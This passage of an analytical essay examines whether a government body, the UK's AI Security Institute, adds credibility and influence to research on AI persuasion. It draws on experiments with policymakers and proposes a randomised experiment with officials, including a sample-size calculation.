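Officials also tend to overlook uncertainty. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) found that policymakers at events run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals. A reader who ignored the wide interval around the *Science* study's estimate for commercial models would conclude that larger models were slightly more persuasive, although the data were also consistent with their being less persuasive.

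The best evidence for an insider's advantage comes from a related experiment, *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in which policymakers chose between programmes to raise school enrolment. They would accept an estimated effect 5.0 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. According to the World Bank's presentation of the experiment, the sample was 156 policy professionals from five workshops, so the estimate is rough. AISI's staff are local experts for British officials in much the same sense, but they have a possible conflict of interest when they recommend their own studies.

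Telling officials about research can change what they do. Hjort and colleagues told mayors about a study which found that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and the share of municipalities using such letters rose by 10 percentage points. That is about six times the gain from the most effective sender in Spain, though the policies and the ways of reaching politicians differed. For a government institute, getting its results to the relevant officials may therefore matter more than having a prestigious name on them.

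### What a government author adds and what it costs

Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues provide a useful way to sort these influences by three qualities of evidence. They studied how research reaches decisions about water management in the United States, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. Evidence is salient if it answers a question decision-makers face at the time, credible if they consider it technically sound, and legitimate if they think the process that produced it was fair and unbiased. Different audiences can judge the same study differently, and a change that improves one quality can weaken another.

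A government author should help most with salience. In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues reviewed 145 studies of what helps or prevents policymakers' use of evidence. They found that timely access to relevant research and good relationships with researchers were among the most important factors. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes departments commissioning research when they cannot fill a gap in their knowledge internally. AISI is already inside its department, so other officials there should get its results early and at no extra cost. But when Slinger asked the department about the *Science* study, the minister's reply contained none of the study's results.

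An institute inside government can also choose its questions to suit the policy calendar. AISI's record on this is mixed. It surveyed voters around the July 2024 general election, but the first of the *Science* experiments began five months after the vote. Large trials take time to design and run, whoever employs the researchers, and ministers can call an election at a few weeks' notice.

The effect on credibility depends on whether readers see the institute as a scientific body or as an arm of government. *Citizens perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* reports an experiment with Dutch citizens on the European Food Safety Authority. Evidence of the agency's expertise made it seem more legitimate and reduced the damage from a bad reputation. AISI has a good claim to expertise because of its technical staff, but readers can credit it for that only if they know it was involved.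 The International AI Safety Report's reference to the *Science* preprint does not mention AISI.

Staff who also help with scientific assessments could bring a paper's findings into them. AISI staff helped run and review that report. AISI's involvement may have helped the paper get noticed, but the report's section on manipulation omitted the study's finding on accuracy.

A government's name on a study could harm its legitimacy. An opposition MP might suspect that a ministry would publish alarming results when ministers wanted new powers and reassuring ones when they did not. AISI's election research is some evidence against this, because it continued after a change of government and produced both alarming and reassuring results. A suspicious reader could still object that the government decides which questions its institute studies.

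Foreign officials may have less reason to trust AISI, or may prefer evidence from their own country. In the enrolment experiment, Vivalt and colleagues found that policymakers preferred an evaluation from another region to a local one only if its estimated effect was 5.8 points larger. However, the mayors in Hjort and colleagues' study did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. AISI's name clearly has some value abroad, since OpenAI, an American company, described the institute's tests in its safety report for GPT-6 Astra. But a company that wants to reassure customers has very different aims from an American regulator, so this is weak evidence of whether foreign governments trust AISI.

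Civil servants also have less freedom than professors to criticise ministers. AISI ended its Trends Report chapter on societal impacts with a call for vigilance and proposed no law, while MPs on the business committee openly criticised the lack of one. AISI's staff may have been cautious because they cannot attack their own department, or because they believe policy is for politicians. Either way, the chapter presents evidence without arguing for action, which makes it easier for a minister to acknowledge it and do nothing.

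AISI's closeness to ministers makes its work salient but can also make it look less independent. Writing papers jointly with universities reduces this problem, because a sceptical MP can cite the *Science* study as research from Oxford even if a civil servant treats it as the department's own work. But if each reader relies on the institution they already trust, much of the paper's acceptance may come from having several institutions on it, and it will be hard to tell how much AISI's involvement contributed.

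### From town halls to AI policy

Most of the officials in these experiments worked in local or provincial government and were considering familiar matters such as taxes, tourism and housing. National officials and legislators make most AI policy, and few of them could check a persuasion experiment themselves. Readers who cannot judge a method have more reason to rely on the author's reputation, so the source of a study could matter more for AI than for the minimum wage. But national officials have specialist advisers who read papers closely, and some of them know the researchers personally.

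Spanish think tanks also have well-known party loyalties, whereas AISI has worked for governments of both main British parties, and many officials outside technology policy may have no opinion of it. An unfamiliar name is unlikely to produce the 18-point or 21-point gap in belief that García-Hombrados and colleagues found, because they measured that gap against a think tank that politicians had reason to distrust. The result for the LSE's name is a better guide, although the LSE is a university rather than a government body.

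Passing a law on persuasive chatbots is also harder than editing a town's Wikipedia page, which can be done in an afternoon. The law needs a definition, a regulator and parliamentary time, and a small increase in trust is unlikely to overcome those obstacles. Findings about how the source of evidence affects policymakers' beliefs therefore probably apply to AI better than findings about how it affects their actions.

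Large databases of policy documents could show whether the same patterns appear outside experiments. Furnas and Wang (2026) assembled about 2 million American policy documents, with nearly a million citations to scientific work, from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations. Their data end in 2021, two years before AISI was founded. With a later collection, researchers could compare papers with and without government authors in the same field, journal and year. This would reduce the problem of tiny numbers, but not the problem that governments choose to work on subjects they already care about.

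### An experiment on AISI's name

Researchers could isolate the effect of the source's name by showing British officials the same finding about AI persuasion under one of three randomly assigned labels: AISI, the University of Oxford or Google DeepMind. The finding could be a single sentence, for example that a chatbot told to argue for one side of a policy question changed people's opinions in a randomised experiment. The first two labels would be true of the *Science* study. Google DeepMind has run its own experiments on chatbots and public policy, so a carefully worded sentence could be true of its work too, and the researchers would not have to deceive the participants.

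The same neutral organisation would invite everyone, as in Spain. An invitation from AISI's own department would give away the purpose and might discourage honest criticism. After reading the finding, participants would say whether they would include it in a briefing for a minister on AI and elections. The researchers could then offer a link to the full paper and record who opened it, since officials may praise evidence they would never take the time to read. Finally, asking participants who did the research would show how many had noticed the label.

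The number of officials required depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose half of those who see the Oxford label would include the finding, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% under the AISI label. For a comparison of two proportions, the number needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.6, and z₁ sets how strict the test is. Three labels allow three comparisons, so dividing the usual 5% risk of a false alarm among them gives a z₁ of 2.394. A z₂ of 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points. The result is 513 officials per label, or 1,539 in all.

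| Difference to detect, from a base of 50% | Officials per label | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,084 | 6,252 |
| 10 points | 513 | 1,539 |
| 18 points, as large as the Spanish gap in belief | 152 | 456 |

A ten-point effect is a sensible target for a study to detect. It is slightly larger than the effect of favourable politics in the American experiment, so it would be worth knowing if a source's name mattered that much. A five-point effect might also be interesting, but detecting it would take more than 6,000 policy officials, and few researchers could recruit that many.

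Recruiting even 1,539 participants would be difficult. Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 people and got 1,713 responses, a rate of about 0.75%. At that rate, the British experiment would need around 205,000 invitations, far more than the number of people who work on AI policy. García-Hombrados and colleagues got 1,600 responses from 17,044 invitations, and at that rate about 16,400 would be enough. The British researchers would probably have to include civil servants from many departments, parliamentary staff and local councillors, then check whether those who deal with technology reacted differently. They would also need to consider who had declined to take part, since officials who answer surveys about research may be unusually interested in it.

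A clear advantage for AISI over Oxford would show that the government name can add weight even when the text is identical. If the results showed no difference, a margin of error of about six points either way would rule out a large effect but not a small one. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions, as it did in the pandemic experiment. The researchers should therefore ask participants beforehand how much they trust government institutes, but testing whether a ten-point effect appeared only among those who trusted them would take a much larger sample.

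The experiment could also include a fourth group, who would see the finding described as joint work by AISI and Oxford, as the university's press release described the *Science* study. If joint credit did better than Oxford alone, AISI's name would have added something to a paper that already had the academic bonus. The extra group would require at least 513 more officials. No version of the experiment could measure the effect of informal conversations within a department.
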